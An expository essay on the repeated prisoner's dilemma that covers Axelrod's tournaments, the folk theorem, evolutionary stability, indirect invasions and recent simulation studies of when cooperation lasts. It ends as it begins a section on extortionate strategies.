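# Fairness or extortion: what learning agents settle on in repeated games

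## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the case for nice strategies

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players face this choice over many rounds, and each can react to what the other did earlier. Political scientists, economists and biologists use it as a standard model of how self-interested parties, such as rival firms, hostile states or senators trading votes, deal with each other when no higher authority can enforce their bargains.

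The best-known lesson of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is hopeful. According to this argument, self-interest alone will lead players who expect to keep meeting to adopt strategies that start by cooperating, punish a defection, forgive it soon afterwards and ask for no more than an even share. Much of this is right, but it combines several claims, and a person could accept some without accepting the others.

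The puzzle goes back to 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked colleagues to play the prisoner's dilemma many times. Theory predicted steady defection, but according to Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak's *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, the colleagues seemed to grow more cooperative as they played. The mathematician John Nash objected that the experiment did not test the theory, because a repeated prisoner's dilemma is a different game from a single one.

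### The game and its payoffs

These are the usual payoffs, with Alice's points first and Bob's second:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each payoff has a conventional letter. T (temptation) is the 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) is the 3 points for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) is the 1 point for mutual defection, and S (sucker's payoff) is the 0 points for cooperating with a defector. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. For the repeated version, theorists also require 2R > T + S, so that players cannot score more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. These payoffs meet both conditions, the second because 6 > 5.

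If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So she defects, Bob reasons the same way, and they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. When the game is played once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

Repetition does not give players a reason to cooperate if both know which round is the last. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) explains this by reasoning backwards from the final round, where neither player has a reason to cooperate because no later round depends on it. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the next-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

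Models therefore usually have no fixed last round. After each round, another follows with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. The expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is 3 rounds at δ = 2/3 and 10 at δ = 0.9. The same mathematics describes an endless game whose players value later payoffs less than earlier ones, so theorists call players "patient" when δ is close to 1.

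### The classic strategies

A full strategy fixes a move for every possible history, and there are far too many histories to list. Much of the theory is limited to memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes, CC, CD, DC and DD, where C means cooperate, D means defect, and the player's own move comes first. A memory-one strategy consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome.

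| Strategy | Opening move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | Cooperate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit for tat | Cooperate | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tit-for-tat player copies the partner's last move. A generous tit-for-tat player does the same but forgives a defection one time in three. This rate comes from the payoffs. Suppose a player forgives with probability q. A partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 3(1 − q) points on average in the next round. The gain and loss are equal at q = 1/3, so this is the most forgiving a very patient player can be before an occasional defection benefits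 the partner.

A player using win-stay lose-shift repeats their last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. A player using grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever.

Axelrod calls a strategy "nice" if it is never the first to defect. Every strategy in the table except always defect is nice. Niceness alone doesn't protect a player from exploitation, since a player who always cooperates is nice but gives a steady defector 5 points every round.

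Many of the differences in the table appear only when a player makes a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the partner retaliates, the first player retaliates in turn, and they alternate defections until another accident occurs, averaging 2.5 points each instead of 3. With rare accidents and a very long game, the pair spends equal time in all four outcomes and averages 2.25 points, the same as two players who choose every move by flipping a coin. Two win-stay lose-shift players return to cooperation after the same accident with only one round of mutual defection.

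But win-stay lose-shift has its own weakness at these payoffs. A player who always defects against it earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. That averages 3, the same as cooperating, but because the 5 comes first, defecting earns a higher expected total at any continuation probability below 1.

### How much patience cooperation needs

Suppose Bob plays tit for tat and Alice knows it. Bob's next move depends only on Alice's last one, so at any moment she faces one of two situations: Bob is about to cooperate, or Bob is about to defect. A best plan needs only one fixed move for each. That leaves three plans to compare, with these expected totals:

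- Always cooperate: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Always defect: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)
- Alternate, starting with a defection: 5 + 0 + 5δ² + 0 + … = 5/(1 − δ²)

Cooperating does at least as well as always defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. It does at least as well as alternating when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. Both conditions have to hold, so tit for tat is an equilibrium with itself when the continuation probability δ is at least 2/3.

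If Bob plays grim trigger instead, Alice can't gain by alternating, because Bob never returns to cooperation after she defects. Cooperating then only has to beat always defecting, and δ = 1/2 is enough for that. At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 points to Alice and steady defection 6.5, so she does better to cooperate against grim trigger. Against tit for tat, she does better to alternate, which is worth about 7.8. Because tit for tat forgives, it is easier to exploit, and Bob needs a longer expected relationship to keep Alice cooperating.

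These numbers are easy to meet, since an expected three rounds is enough. But always defect is also an equilibrium with itself at every continuation probability, because cooperating with a partner who will defect regardless only loses points. The calculation proves that cooperation can hold once it is in place, but gives no reason to think that players will reach it.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for such a reason by experiment. In 1979 he invited specialists to submit computer programs for a round-robin tournament, and fourteen entered. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random, and Axelrod ranked the entries by total points. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won. Its author, Anatol Rapoport, had studied the game for years.

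*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) contains the score table (the Rapoport here is Amnon, not Anatol). Over 200 rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 600 points each, and two who always defect earn 200 each. Tit for tat averaged 504. The top eight programs were all nice, and the eighth scored 472, well ahead of the ninth at 401.

Axelrod then circulated the results and ran a second tournament. Its 62 entrants could design their programs around the lessons of the first (Axelrod, 1980, *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). This time they did not know how long the games would last. Anatol Rapoport resubmitted tit for tat, and it won again.

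Axelrod credited tit for tat's victories to a combination of properties. It was nice, which helped it avoid needless conflict. It retaliated at once, which discouraged partners from defecting, and it forgave, which let cooperation resume. It was also clear enough for partners to work out its strategy. He also credited its lack of envy. A tit-for-tat player does not try to outscore its partner, and never can. The program won both tournaments by doing fairly well with nearly everybody, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. Axelrod suspected that these properties "would work in a world where any strategy was possible".

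Two contests are limited evidence for that conclusion, and later work gives several reasons to doubt it. One is that the results depended on which programs entered. In the first tournament, scores against two programs that were not nice, Downing and Graaskamp, largely determined the order of the eight nice ones. Tit for tat scored 597 points against each of them, while the third-place program scored 158 against one and 433 against the other. When Rapoport and colleagues replayed the top eight entries against one another, tit for tat tied for last place.

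Two of those eight had beaten tit for tat 600 to 595, which would fit a program that cooperated for 198 rounds and defected in the last two. Both sides would have 594 points after the 198 rounds of cooperation. The defecting program would then add 5 and 1, while tit for tat would add 0 and 1. Even among the "nice" entries, a program could score more by defecting near a known ending.

The tournament's format also affects which program wins. Rapoport and colleagues used the original scores to recompute the tournament as a two-stage contest, with preliminary groups and a final, for all 756,756 ways of dividing the entries into three groups of five. Tit for tat won 11% of these contests, while the original runner-up, by Tideman and Chieruzzi, won 30%. Nice programs as a class held up far better than tit for tat, with the same eight winning 99.7% of the contests.

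In the fullest re-examination, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 1980 code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times to average out chance. Tit for tat, Axelrod's original winner, won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate related strategy by Otto Borufsen won 31%. When Knight and colleagues added one to four outside strategies, in every possible combination, tit for tat still won between 61% and 85% of the time.

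They attribute tit for tat's strong result partly to the other programs in the tournament. Many entrants had read about the first tournament and wrote programs that resembled tit for tat or cooperated with it, and 75% of all moves were cooperative. When each move had a 1% chance of being switched to its opposite, cooperation fell to 65% and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten.

Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament of 272 strategies without errors. Borufsen's strategy was again the best of Axelrod's original entries, but it came sixteenth. Researchers had produced eleven of the top sixteen by automated training instead of designing them by hand. This training dates from *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), which tuned strategies against more than 170 opponents until each trained strategy could win a standard tournament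 against that collection.

The trained strategies cooperate with each other and, according to Knight and colleagues, exploit weak players. Their play fits a revised set of maxims that includes being "a little envious" and accepts cleverness. The popular lesson still holds for cooperation among strong players, but its advice never to try to come out ahead does not, at least in a field with many weak players.

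### The folk theorem

The folk theorem is a general result about repeated games. It covers every pair of average payoffs, equal or unequal, that the two players could produce by some pattern of moves and that gives each more than the 1 point of mutual defection. For each such pair, some equilibrium yields those payoffs if the continuation probability is close enough to 1. Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986 that the theorem always holds for two players who discount the future.

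Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, points out that the prisoner's dilemma is the easy case. Mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the single round and the worst outcome one player can force on the other. The threat to defect forever if the other player departs from the pattern is therefore both severe and believable.

Steady cooperation at 3 points each is one of the outcomes this threat can support. In another, Bob cooperates in every round, while Alice cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. If either departs from this pattern, both defect from then on. Alice averages 4 points a round and Bob 1.5.

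Bob can choose only between an average of 1.5 points per round and the 1 point per round he gets once the pattern breaks. He is most tempted to defect in the odd rounds, when he could earn 5 points before the punishment starts. From there, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − δ²) to him and defecting is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so he keeps cooperating if the continuation probability δ is at least about 0.85. In Axelrod's second tournament, where each move had a nominal 0.35% chance of being the last, δ was above 0.99.

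So the theorem that explains how patient players can cooperate also explains how they can settle into a lopsided arrangement, or into none. More patience enlarges the set of outcomes they can sustain. According to the lecture slides for MIT's *Repeated Games*, analysts sometimes assume that players coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium when one exists. That may be a sensible working assumption, but it isn't evidence that players do so.

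### Efficiency, fairness and the five premises

Alice and Bob's lopsided arrangement shows the difference between efficiency, which is how much the players earn together, and fairness, which is how evenly they split it. The word "cooperation" tends to blur the two. Mutual defection is perfectly fair but earns the pair only 2 of the 6 points available each round. The lopsided arrangement earns 5.5 but is very unfair, because Alice gains 3 points a round compared with mutual defection and Bob gains half a point.

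At these payoffs, only steady mutual cooperation earns the full joint total of 6, so full efficiency also means an even split. The link between efficiency and an even split is already weak just below full efficiency. Alice and Bob cooperate 75% of the time, the same rate as in Axelrod's second tournament, so the cooperation rate alone would not distinguish their play from that tournament, where the leading programs shared their gains almost evenly.

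With that distinction in hand, the claim that repeated dealings push parties toward nice, forgiving strategies breaks into five premises.

1. **Patient players can sustain cooperation.** The arithmetic for tit for tat and grim trigger shows this directly, and the folk theorem generalises it. Of the five, this premise is the secure one, as long as "can" does not quietly turn into "will".

2. **Strategies that sustain cooperation last.** Being an equilibrium means only that no one gains by switching. Someone who switches without losing anything is another matter. Among tit-for-tat players an unconditional cooperator does just as well as everybody else, so such players can multiply by chance and leave an opening for defectors, a process that Hilbe and colleagues describe as neutral drift.

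3. **Nobody gains by demanding more than an even share.** Axelrod's advice against envy depends on this, and it is a premise about fairness where the previous two concern efficiency. It could fail while they hold, in which case cooperation would be common, durable and lopsided. Hilbe and colleagues describe "extortionate" strategies with which one player secures, say, twice the partner's gain over mutual defection, while the partner can still do no better than cooperate.

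4. **Agents that learn end up there.** Axelrod's entrants wrote their programs in advance, and none of them revised a program between games. A person, or a piece of software, that adjusts its play according to what has paid off so far might find its way to tit for tat. It might equally get stuck in mutual defection, or learn to put up with a bad deal because each concession pays slightly better than resisting.

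5. **All this holds when the parties are unequal.** The standard game gives both players the same payoffs, the same two moves and the same stake in continuing. Tit for tat deters Alice because Bob can hurt her as much as she can hurt him. If she can walk away more cheaply than he can, or loses less when cooperation breaks down, his retaliation carries less weight, and nothing in the symmetric calculation tells him how much.

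## Stability: why nice strategies drift away and what slows the drift

Premise 2 is that strategies which sustain cooperation last. Theorists test it by replacing Alice and Bob with a population whose members meet in pairs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players with high scores leave more offspring, or attract more imitators, than players with low scores. Occasionally a mutant appears, meaning a player with a different strategy. Cooperation lasts if a population of cooperators can survive whatever mutants appear.

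Without mistakes or other complications, some sequence of mutants can undo any cooperative strategy. Steady defection has the same weakness, so it is more useful to ask how much time a population spends in each state. Published answers range from "mostly defecting" to "cooperating almost always", depending on a few assumptions.

### Two tests of stability

Let E(A, B) stand for the expected total of a player with strategy A against a partner with strategy B. Where nearly everyone uses strategy S, a mutant with strategy M mostly meets S players, so selection depends first on whether E(M, S) is above or below E(S, S). The rare meetings between mutants matter only if those two are equal. John Maynard Smith and George Price turned this reasoning into a definition in 1973. S is evolutionarily stable if, for every possible mutant M, either

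- E(S, S) > E(M, S), or
- E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M).

Neutral stability is defined the same way, except that the final > becomes ≥. A neutrally stable strategy never does worse than a rare mutant, but it may tie with one, in which case selection favors neither. The number of these neutral mutants then rises and falls by chance, which biologists call drift. Most such mutants die out, but because all N players have equal prospects, a single mutant's strategy has a 1-in-N chance of taking over the population.

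Tit for tat passes the weaker test but fails the stricter one. At a continuation probability of δ = 0.9, two players expect 30 points each whether both play tit for tat, both always cooperate, or one plays each strategy, so always cooperate is a neutral mutant. No mutant can do better than tie if δ is above 2/3, because a mutant that scores as well against tit for tat as tit for tat does must cooperate with it in every round, and two such mutants also cooperate with each other in every round.

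### Why no strategy passes the stricter test

Axelrod had argued that reciprocal strategies, once established, were evolutionarily stable. In reply, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that this fails for every pure strategy, meaning any strategy that leaves no move to chance. Dal Bó and Pujals (2020), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, summarise the reason. Two players with the same pure strategy follow a single course of play, and a mutant can follow that course exactly while differing only in how it would respond to a departure from it. Since neither player departs, the mutant scores the same as the original strategy.

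A tie between two strategies can break when a third is present. For example, suppose two kinds of mutant enter a tit-for-tat population at δ = 0.9. Players of "tit for two tats" retaliate only after two defections in a row. Players of "suspicious tit for tat" defect in the first round and then copy their partner.

Against suspicious tit for tat, a tit-for-tat player falls into alternating defections and expects 23.7 points. A tit-for-two-tats player ignores the first defection, cooperates from the second round on, and expects 27. Tit for tat and tit for two tats score the same against everyone else, so tit for two tats gains ground as long as mutation supplies a few suspicious players. These suspicious players start at a disadvantage because they get 26.3 points against tit for tat, while everyone else gets 30. They get 32 against tit for two tats, so they do better as it spreads.

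A similar trick works against any pure strategy S. Suppose a visitor makes a surprise move in round one, to which S players have a fixed reply in round two. A mutant plays just like an S player, except that after this surprise it gives the opposite reply and then defects for good. The visitor cooperates forever with anyone who gave the opposite reply and defects forever against anyone who gave the usual one. Compared with an S player facing this visitor, the mutant loses at most 2 points in round two and gains at least 4 in every later round, so it scores higher overall whenever δ is above 1/3. In all other meetings the mutant scores the same as an S player, so a handful of visitors is enough for it to spread.

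The argument shows that the failure isn't due to tit for tat's particular faults. But the visitor is contrived, and real populations might not produce one.

### From tit for tat to defection

The economist Matthijs van Veelen named this kind of two-step process "indirect invasion". *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes the simplest case, in which unconditional cooperators drift into a population playing tit for tat, and defectors can then enter.

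The arithmetic at δ = 0.9 is short. A defector expects 50 points from an unconditional cooperator. From a tit-for-tat player the defector gets 5 points once and 1 point a round afterwards, for an expected 14. The existing players all expect 30 points. If a share x of them are unconditional cooperators, a rare defector comes out ahead when

50x + 14(1 − x) > 30, or x > 0.44.

For other continuation probabilities δ, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2δ), which is one quarter at δ = 2/3 and approaches one half as games get very long. Longer games therefore protect cooperation better, but however long they are, defectors can enter once more than half the population has stopped retaliating. Such a population is just as open to a player who seeks a larger share without defecting outright.

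In a population of 100, a single unconditional cooperator has about a 1-in-45 chance of spreading by drift to this threshold. Over enough generations, at least one such mutant is close to certain to do so.

Defectors who invade the population don't always take it over. Once they are common enough to matter, tit-for-tat players do better than unconditional cooperators, because they still expect 9 points against a defector while unconditional cooperators expect none. Tit for tat's share of the cooperative players therefore starts to recover. If the defectors arrived when the population had only just crossed the threshold, tit for tat may recover in time to drive them out.

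### From defection back to cooperation

Populations of defectors can drift in the same way. When everyone always defects, each player expects 10 points at δ = 0.9. Suspicious tit for tat is a neutral mutant in this population, because a player using it defects first and then copies the other player's defections. But that player would return cooperation if another player cooperated.

García and van Veelen's second mutant offers it by cooperating in the first two rounds and copying the partner from the third. The newcomer expects 27 points from a suspicious player and 8.1 from an unconditional defector. If the suspicious players' share is y, the newcomer does better than the residents when

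27y + 8.1(1 − y) > 10, or y > 0.10.

At δ = 0.99, even a 1% share is enough. The suspicious players profit too, earning 32 points from each newcomer, so the population moves toward about nine newcomers for every suspicious player, and cooperation returns. This route fails if δ is below 1/3, because the game is then too short for the newcomer to earn back the opening loss.

How often the right mutants appear, and in what order, turn out to matter more than the drift thresholds. On the thresholds alone, cooperation looks much easier to enter than to leave, since entering takes a 10% drift and leaving takes 44%.

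### The general theorem and the simulations

*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that if the continuation probability is high enough, every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. This means that no strategy in the game is robust against indirect invasions, a concept van Veelen introduced in *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012), although many are neutrally stable.

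Intuitively, the threat of punishment keeps players cooperating in a cooperative equilibrium, and when the threat works nobody has to carry it out. A player who has lost the ability to punish therefore scores the same as everyone else. Once enough players have lost it, a player can score higher by cheating than by cooperating.

The theorem covers strategies with unlimited memory, including some that no computer could run, so *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that smarter strategies will eventually be displaced too.

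Because the theorem covers only what can happen, the same researchers ran simulations to see how often it does. They represented each strategy as a finite state automaton, a machine with internal states, a move for each state, and rules that determine the next state from the partner's move. Tit for tat needs two states and always defect needs one. A mutation adds a state, deletes one, changes a move or changes a rule. The automata have no fixed size limit, so evolution can reach strategies of any length.

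García and van Veelen show runs with 512 or 1,024 players, a continuation probability of 0.75, and a 1-in-10,000 chance that a player mutates in each generation. The payoffs were the usual ones except that the temptation was 4 instead of 5. Average scores swung between cooperation and defection. The researchers also wrote a program that finds the best possible reply to any automaton, which let them check whether the common strategies were equilibria. In large populations, nearly all were. The populations moved from one equilibrium to another, and indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of those moves in populations above 500 and 100% at 1,000 players.

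Earlier simulations had often made cooperation look more stable, partly because they were short. Axelrod ran one in 1987 with 20 players for 50 to 150 generations and found mostly strategies like tit for tat, though cycles already appeared. David Fogel's 1993 simulation ran for at most 1,000 generations, long enough for cooperation to emerge but too short to show whether it would collapse. Kristian Lindgren's runs lasted up to 90,000 generations and showed the cycles clearly.

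In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012), van Veelen, García, Rand and Nowak reported that defection was "substantially more frequent than cooperation", and concluded that repetition alone does not produce high levels of cooperation. An earlier paper, *In and out of equilibrium* (2010), had expected more cooperation, with populations that were on average somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative. Both papers describe averages over populations that never settle, and neither supports the premise that nice strategies stay once they arrive.

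### Meeting one's own kind

The 2012 study also simulated a small amount of assortment, meaning that players met others with their own strategy somewhat more often than under the random pairing of its earlier simulations. Populations then reached high levels of cooperation through conditional strategies. Assortment arises easily when people live in groups or near their relatives.

A little is enough because assortment gives cooperators a direct way into a population of defectors. Suppose a rare tit-for-tat player meets another with probability r, and otherwise meets a defector. At δ = 0.9 the payoffs are 30 and 9 points, and the defectors expect 10. Tit for tat then spreads when

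30r + 9(1 − r) > 10, or r > 0.048.

In this example, assortment mainly shortens periods of defection. If just 5% of encounters are with one's own kind, defection can end without suspicious players drifting in first. Assortment does much less to prevent defection from returning. Defectors can invade a tit-for-tat population once about 47% of it has become unconditional cooperators, up from 44% without assortment.

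It is less certain whether this explains human cooperation. Boyd and colleagues (2014) point out that the explanation would seem to apply to many group-living vertebrates, yet reciprocity is very rare among them. They add that third parties often enforce reciprocity between pairs of people through social norms, which no model of isolated pairs includes.

Players can also create assortment by leaving bad partners. In *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2024), either player can end a partnership after any round and join a pool to find someone new. Nobody in the pool knows how anyone else has behaved.

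If everyone cooperates from the first round, a player can defect, leave and repeat with a new partner, earning 5 points in every round. A population in which everyone opens with cooperation therefore cannot be in equilibrium under these rules. To sustain cooperation, new partners need a trust-building phase, a few rounds of mutual defection that lower the payoff from starting again.

The number of opening rounds of mutual defection needed to deter cheating depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one round is not enough at any δ below 1, because a cheat who sits through it, defects on the now cooperative partner and leaves will average more than an honest player. Two rounds are enough once δ is at least 0.62. At δ = 0.9, honest players then average 2.62 points a round instead of 3, because the option to leave makes those two rounds necessary.

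Yet the option to leave raised cooperation. Graser and colleagues simulated populations of 100 over a wide range of benefits and continuation probabilities. Cooperation was at least as high with the option as without it in every case, and 42% higher on average. They warn that the exact figure depends on where they chose to end the range.

Their explanation is that players who punish by leaving stay with cooperators and drop defectors, who then return to the pool and mostly meet one another. When defectors are very rare, leaving is a weaker punishment than staying and defecting forever, because it frees the defector to find another victim. Leaving becomes the stronger punishment as defectors become more common. In mixed populations, it also does more to remove the lenient players whose presence lets defectors invade. Partner choice improves the average outcome, but every equilibrium can still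 be invaded indirectly.

### How large an invasion a strategy can repel

Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak responded differently to Boyd and Lorberbaum. Since ties are unavoidable, they accepted the weaker notion of stability and compared strategies by how many invaders each can withstand. Dal Bó and Pujals report that this 1997 analysis found cooperative and retaliatory strategies to be the most robust.

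By that measure, tit for tat does much better than always defect. At δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat players outscore defectors whenever they make up more than 6% of the population, so a group just over that size arriving together can invade a population of defectors. Tit for tat is less resistant to invaders who defect in the first round, cooperate afterwards with anyone who also defected in that round, and defect forever against everybody else. It needs about 54% of the population to outscore them.

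This gives retaliatory cooperation an advantage, and it explains why cooperators can spread so fast once they have a foothold. But the advantage applies only to invasions that arrive all at once. It doesn't protect against indirect invasions, which begin when a single neutral mutant arrives and spreads by luck.

### Mistakes

A mutant ties with the established strategy only if the situations in which they would act differently never arise. In 1989 Robert Boyd pointed out that if players occasionally make the wrong move by accident, every situation arises sooner or later. Players then have to carry out their threats, and a mutant without those threats no longer scores exactly the same. With mistakes, some strategies can be evolutionarily stable after all.

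In very long games with rare mistakes, two tit-for-tat players average only 2.25 points a round because mistakes set off repeated retaliation, while an unconditional cooperator averages close to 3 against tit for tat. Mistakes therefore speed up tit for tat's decline, since always cooperating now does better against tit-for-tat players than tit for tat does, instead of just as well.

Win-stay lose-shift resists this drift. After a mistake by either side, a player using it defects against an unconditional cooperator, meets no retaliation, and keeps defecting until the next mistake. The unconditional cooperator averages 1.5 points a round, while win-stay lose-shift players earn nearly 3 with each other, so selection removes unconditional cooperators before they can accumulate.

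Dal Bó and Pujals turned this into a general test. They ask whether a strategy can repel every invasion below some fixed size, whatever finite collection of other strategies the invaders use, when players are very patient and mistakes very rare. Always defect fails because the largest invasion of grim trigger players it can repel shrinks towards zero as players become more patient. Without mistakes, it can hold out only if the invaders are less than 5.9% of the population at δ = 0.9, or 0.5% at δ = 0.99. Small mistakes don't change this trend.

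Grim trigger also fails, as does every other strategy that at some point gives up cooperating for good. Mistakes eventually push players of these strategies into permanent defection, and a mutant willing to resume cooperating with a like-minded partner does better.

The strategies that pass include win-stay lose-shift and a family of trigger strategies that punish for a limited number of rounds. At payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, win-stay lose-shift is a borderline case, because a steady defector averages 3 against it, the same as each player gets from mutual cooperation. Against a trigger strategy with two rounds of punishment, a steady defector gets 5, 1, 1 in a repeating cycle, an average of 2.33.

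Dal Bó and Pujals prove that among symmetric strategies, whose players react to what happened regardless of who did it, only efficient ones can pass the test. Tit for tat is not symmetric, because a player's next move depends on which of the two defected. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin reached a similar conclusion in 1993 about strategies of limited complexity facing one type of invader at a time.

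These are the strongest theoretical results in favour of lasting cooperation, and they support forgiveness in particular. But they come from a model of an infinitely large population, where luck averages out and drift plays no part. If mistakes are very rare, a slightly too lenient strategy has only a tiny disadvantage, which chance can still outweigh in a finite population. Mistakes also don't favour cooperation by themselves. Boyd, and later Yong-Gwan Kim, found that a great many strategies can be stable when players make mistakes. Only the additional requirement of a large margin of safety rules out the inefficient ones.

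### The cost of complicated strategies

A second way to break ties is to penalise complexity, which favours defection. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) subtracts a small amount from a player's payoff for each state in its automaton. Tit for tat has two states. An unconditional cooperator has one, so it gets the same 30 points with half the penalty, and any unused capacity to punish becomes a disadvantage. Always defect also has only one state, and any other strategy that defects throughout against defectors needs more states and does slightly worse. Always defect is therefore evolutionarily stable, and no other strategy is.

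Cooperative strategies can still be neutrally stable if the cost is small enough, but their players must open with at least one defection. The opening uses the same states that punish a cheat, so selection cannot remove them. Cheating sends both players back to the start. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, deterring cheating takes two opening defections when δ is above 0.62. This is the same number as in the model of partner choice, because a cheat loses exactly as much by starting over with an old partner as by starting with a new one.

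Even these strategies have neutral mutants. A mutation can rewire the automaton to treat a defection like a cooperation without adding any states, and always defect can then invade. In theory, that leaves always defect as the only stable strategy.

In simulations with low costs, finite populations don't stay at this strategy, even though it is the only evolutionarily stable one. A slightly larger automaton that would respond to cooperation is then almost neutral, so it can become common enough by chance for cooperators to invade. Van Veelen and García accordingly found that populations moved through a range of cooperation levels.

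### Frequent mutation in large populations

The most encouraging results come from changing how often new strategies appear. Many evolutionary models assume that mutations are so rare that each mutant dies out or takes over before the next one appears. Josef Tkadlec, Christian Hilbe and Martin Nowak dropped that assumption in 2023 and found that mutation makes cooperation more common. But their populations had only 100 or 200 members, and cooperation hardly evolved when cooperating required a large sacrifice.

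In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) repeated the exercise with much larger populations. Nowak also co-authored the pessimistic 2012 study.

In each generation, every player picks a random partner for a repeated game. Afterwards, a player either switches to a random new strategy, with a probability equal to the mutation rate, or picks another player at random and tends to copy that player's strategy if it scored higher. Most of the simulations use memory-one strategies and games so long that only the average payoff per round matters.

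Nowak used the donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and set the payoffs so that a cooperator gives up 0.95 to give the other player 1. Mutual cooperation then earns each player 0.05 a round, while defecting against a cooperator earns 1, which makes the dilemma far harsher than the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Even so, with 1,000 players, fairly strong selection and a mutation rate between 0.005 and 0.05, the population spent nearly all its time cooperating. Populations of 100 often failed to do so. In runs where players remembered two rounds and cooperators gave up almost the same amount, average payoffs were 54% of the maximum with 100 players, 97% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000.

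Nowak's account of how cooperation ends matches the indirect invasions, in that reciprocators drift into being too lenient and defectors then invade. Frequent mutation slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation in a large population by keeping many strategies present at once, but in a small population it only disrupts cooperation.

Mutation helps cooperators hold on, but the measured durations suggest that it helps far more by constantly supplying the reciprocal strategies that end defection. With 1,000 players and moderately strong selection, raising the mutation rate from very low levels to its best value made spells of cooperation about 2.5 times as long, reaching around 50,000 generations. Spells of defection shrank from about 80,000 generations to a few hundred at a mutation rate of 0.005.

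In the same figures, cooperation lasts about 20,000 generations at a time when mutation is very rare, and defection lasts about 80,000. The population therefore cooperates roughly a fifth of the time, which is similar to the result in the 2012 study.

At a cost of 0.99, cooperation fails in populations below about 2,500, and between 0.997 and 0.998 it collapses even with 10,000 players. Very strong selection also hurts cooperation, because players then copy the strategy with the highest current payoff so reliably that a population of defectors rarely starts cooperating. Some games lose efficiency when accidental moves reach about 1 in 100. The results were essentially unchanged when Nowak gave games a 0.1% chance of ending after each round, but such games still last 1,000 rounds on average.

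### Where the assumptions part

Put next to one another, the pessimistic and optimistic results barely conflict. They describe different conditions:

| Work | Expected rounds | Accidental moves | Where new strategies come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* | 4 | None | About one mutant every ten generations among 1,024 players, by small edits to existing strategies | Cycles of cooperation and defection |
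| Dal Bó and Pujals | Very many | Rare | A fixed set of strategies, with no drift | Forgiving, efficient strategies repel sizeable invasions |
| Nowak | Unlimited | At least 1 in 10,000 | About ten mutants per generation among 1,000 players, from all memory-one strategies | Cooperation almost all the time |

Population size cannot be the whole explanation, since populations of about 1,000 appear on both sides. The supply of new strategies also differs a hundredfold, and the games differ greatly in length. No one has varied all of these together, so we don't know how much each contributes.

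Nowak's least realistic assumption may be how mutants arise. A mutating player can switch to any memory-one strategy, but the draw favours extreme ones. Each of the four probabilities has a one-in-three chance of being as close to 0 as the model allows and a one-in-three chance of being as close to 1. When Nowak drew the probabilities uniformly instead, many games no longer reached their maximum payoff.

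People and animals more often adjust what they already do, and Nowak cites two earlier studies suggesting that this makes cooperation less likely. Julián García and Arne Traulsen found less cooperation when mutations were restricted than when they could range widely. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that mutual cooperation is harder to evolve when mutants stay close to the strategies they come from.

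## Extortion: how one player can enforce an unequal split

Premise 3 is that nobody gains by demanding more than an even share. The folk theorem allows unequal splits, but only if both players keep to the pattern that produces them. Until 2012, researchers generally assumed that a single player had no simple way to impose an unequal split.

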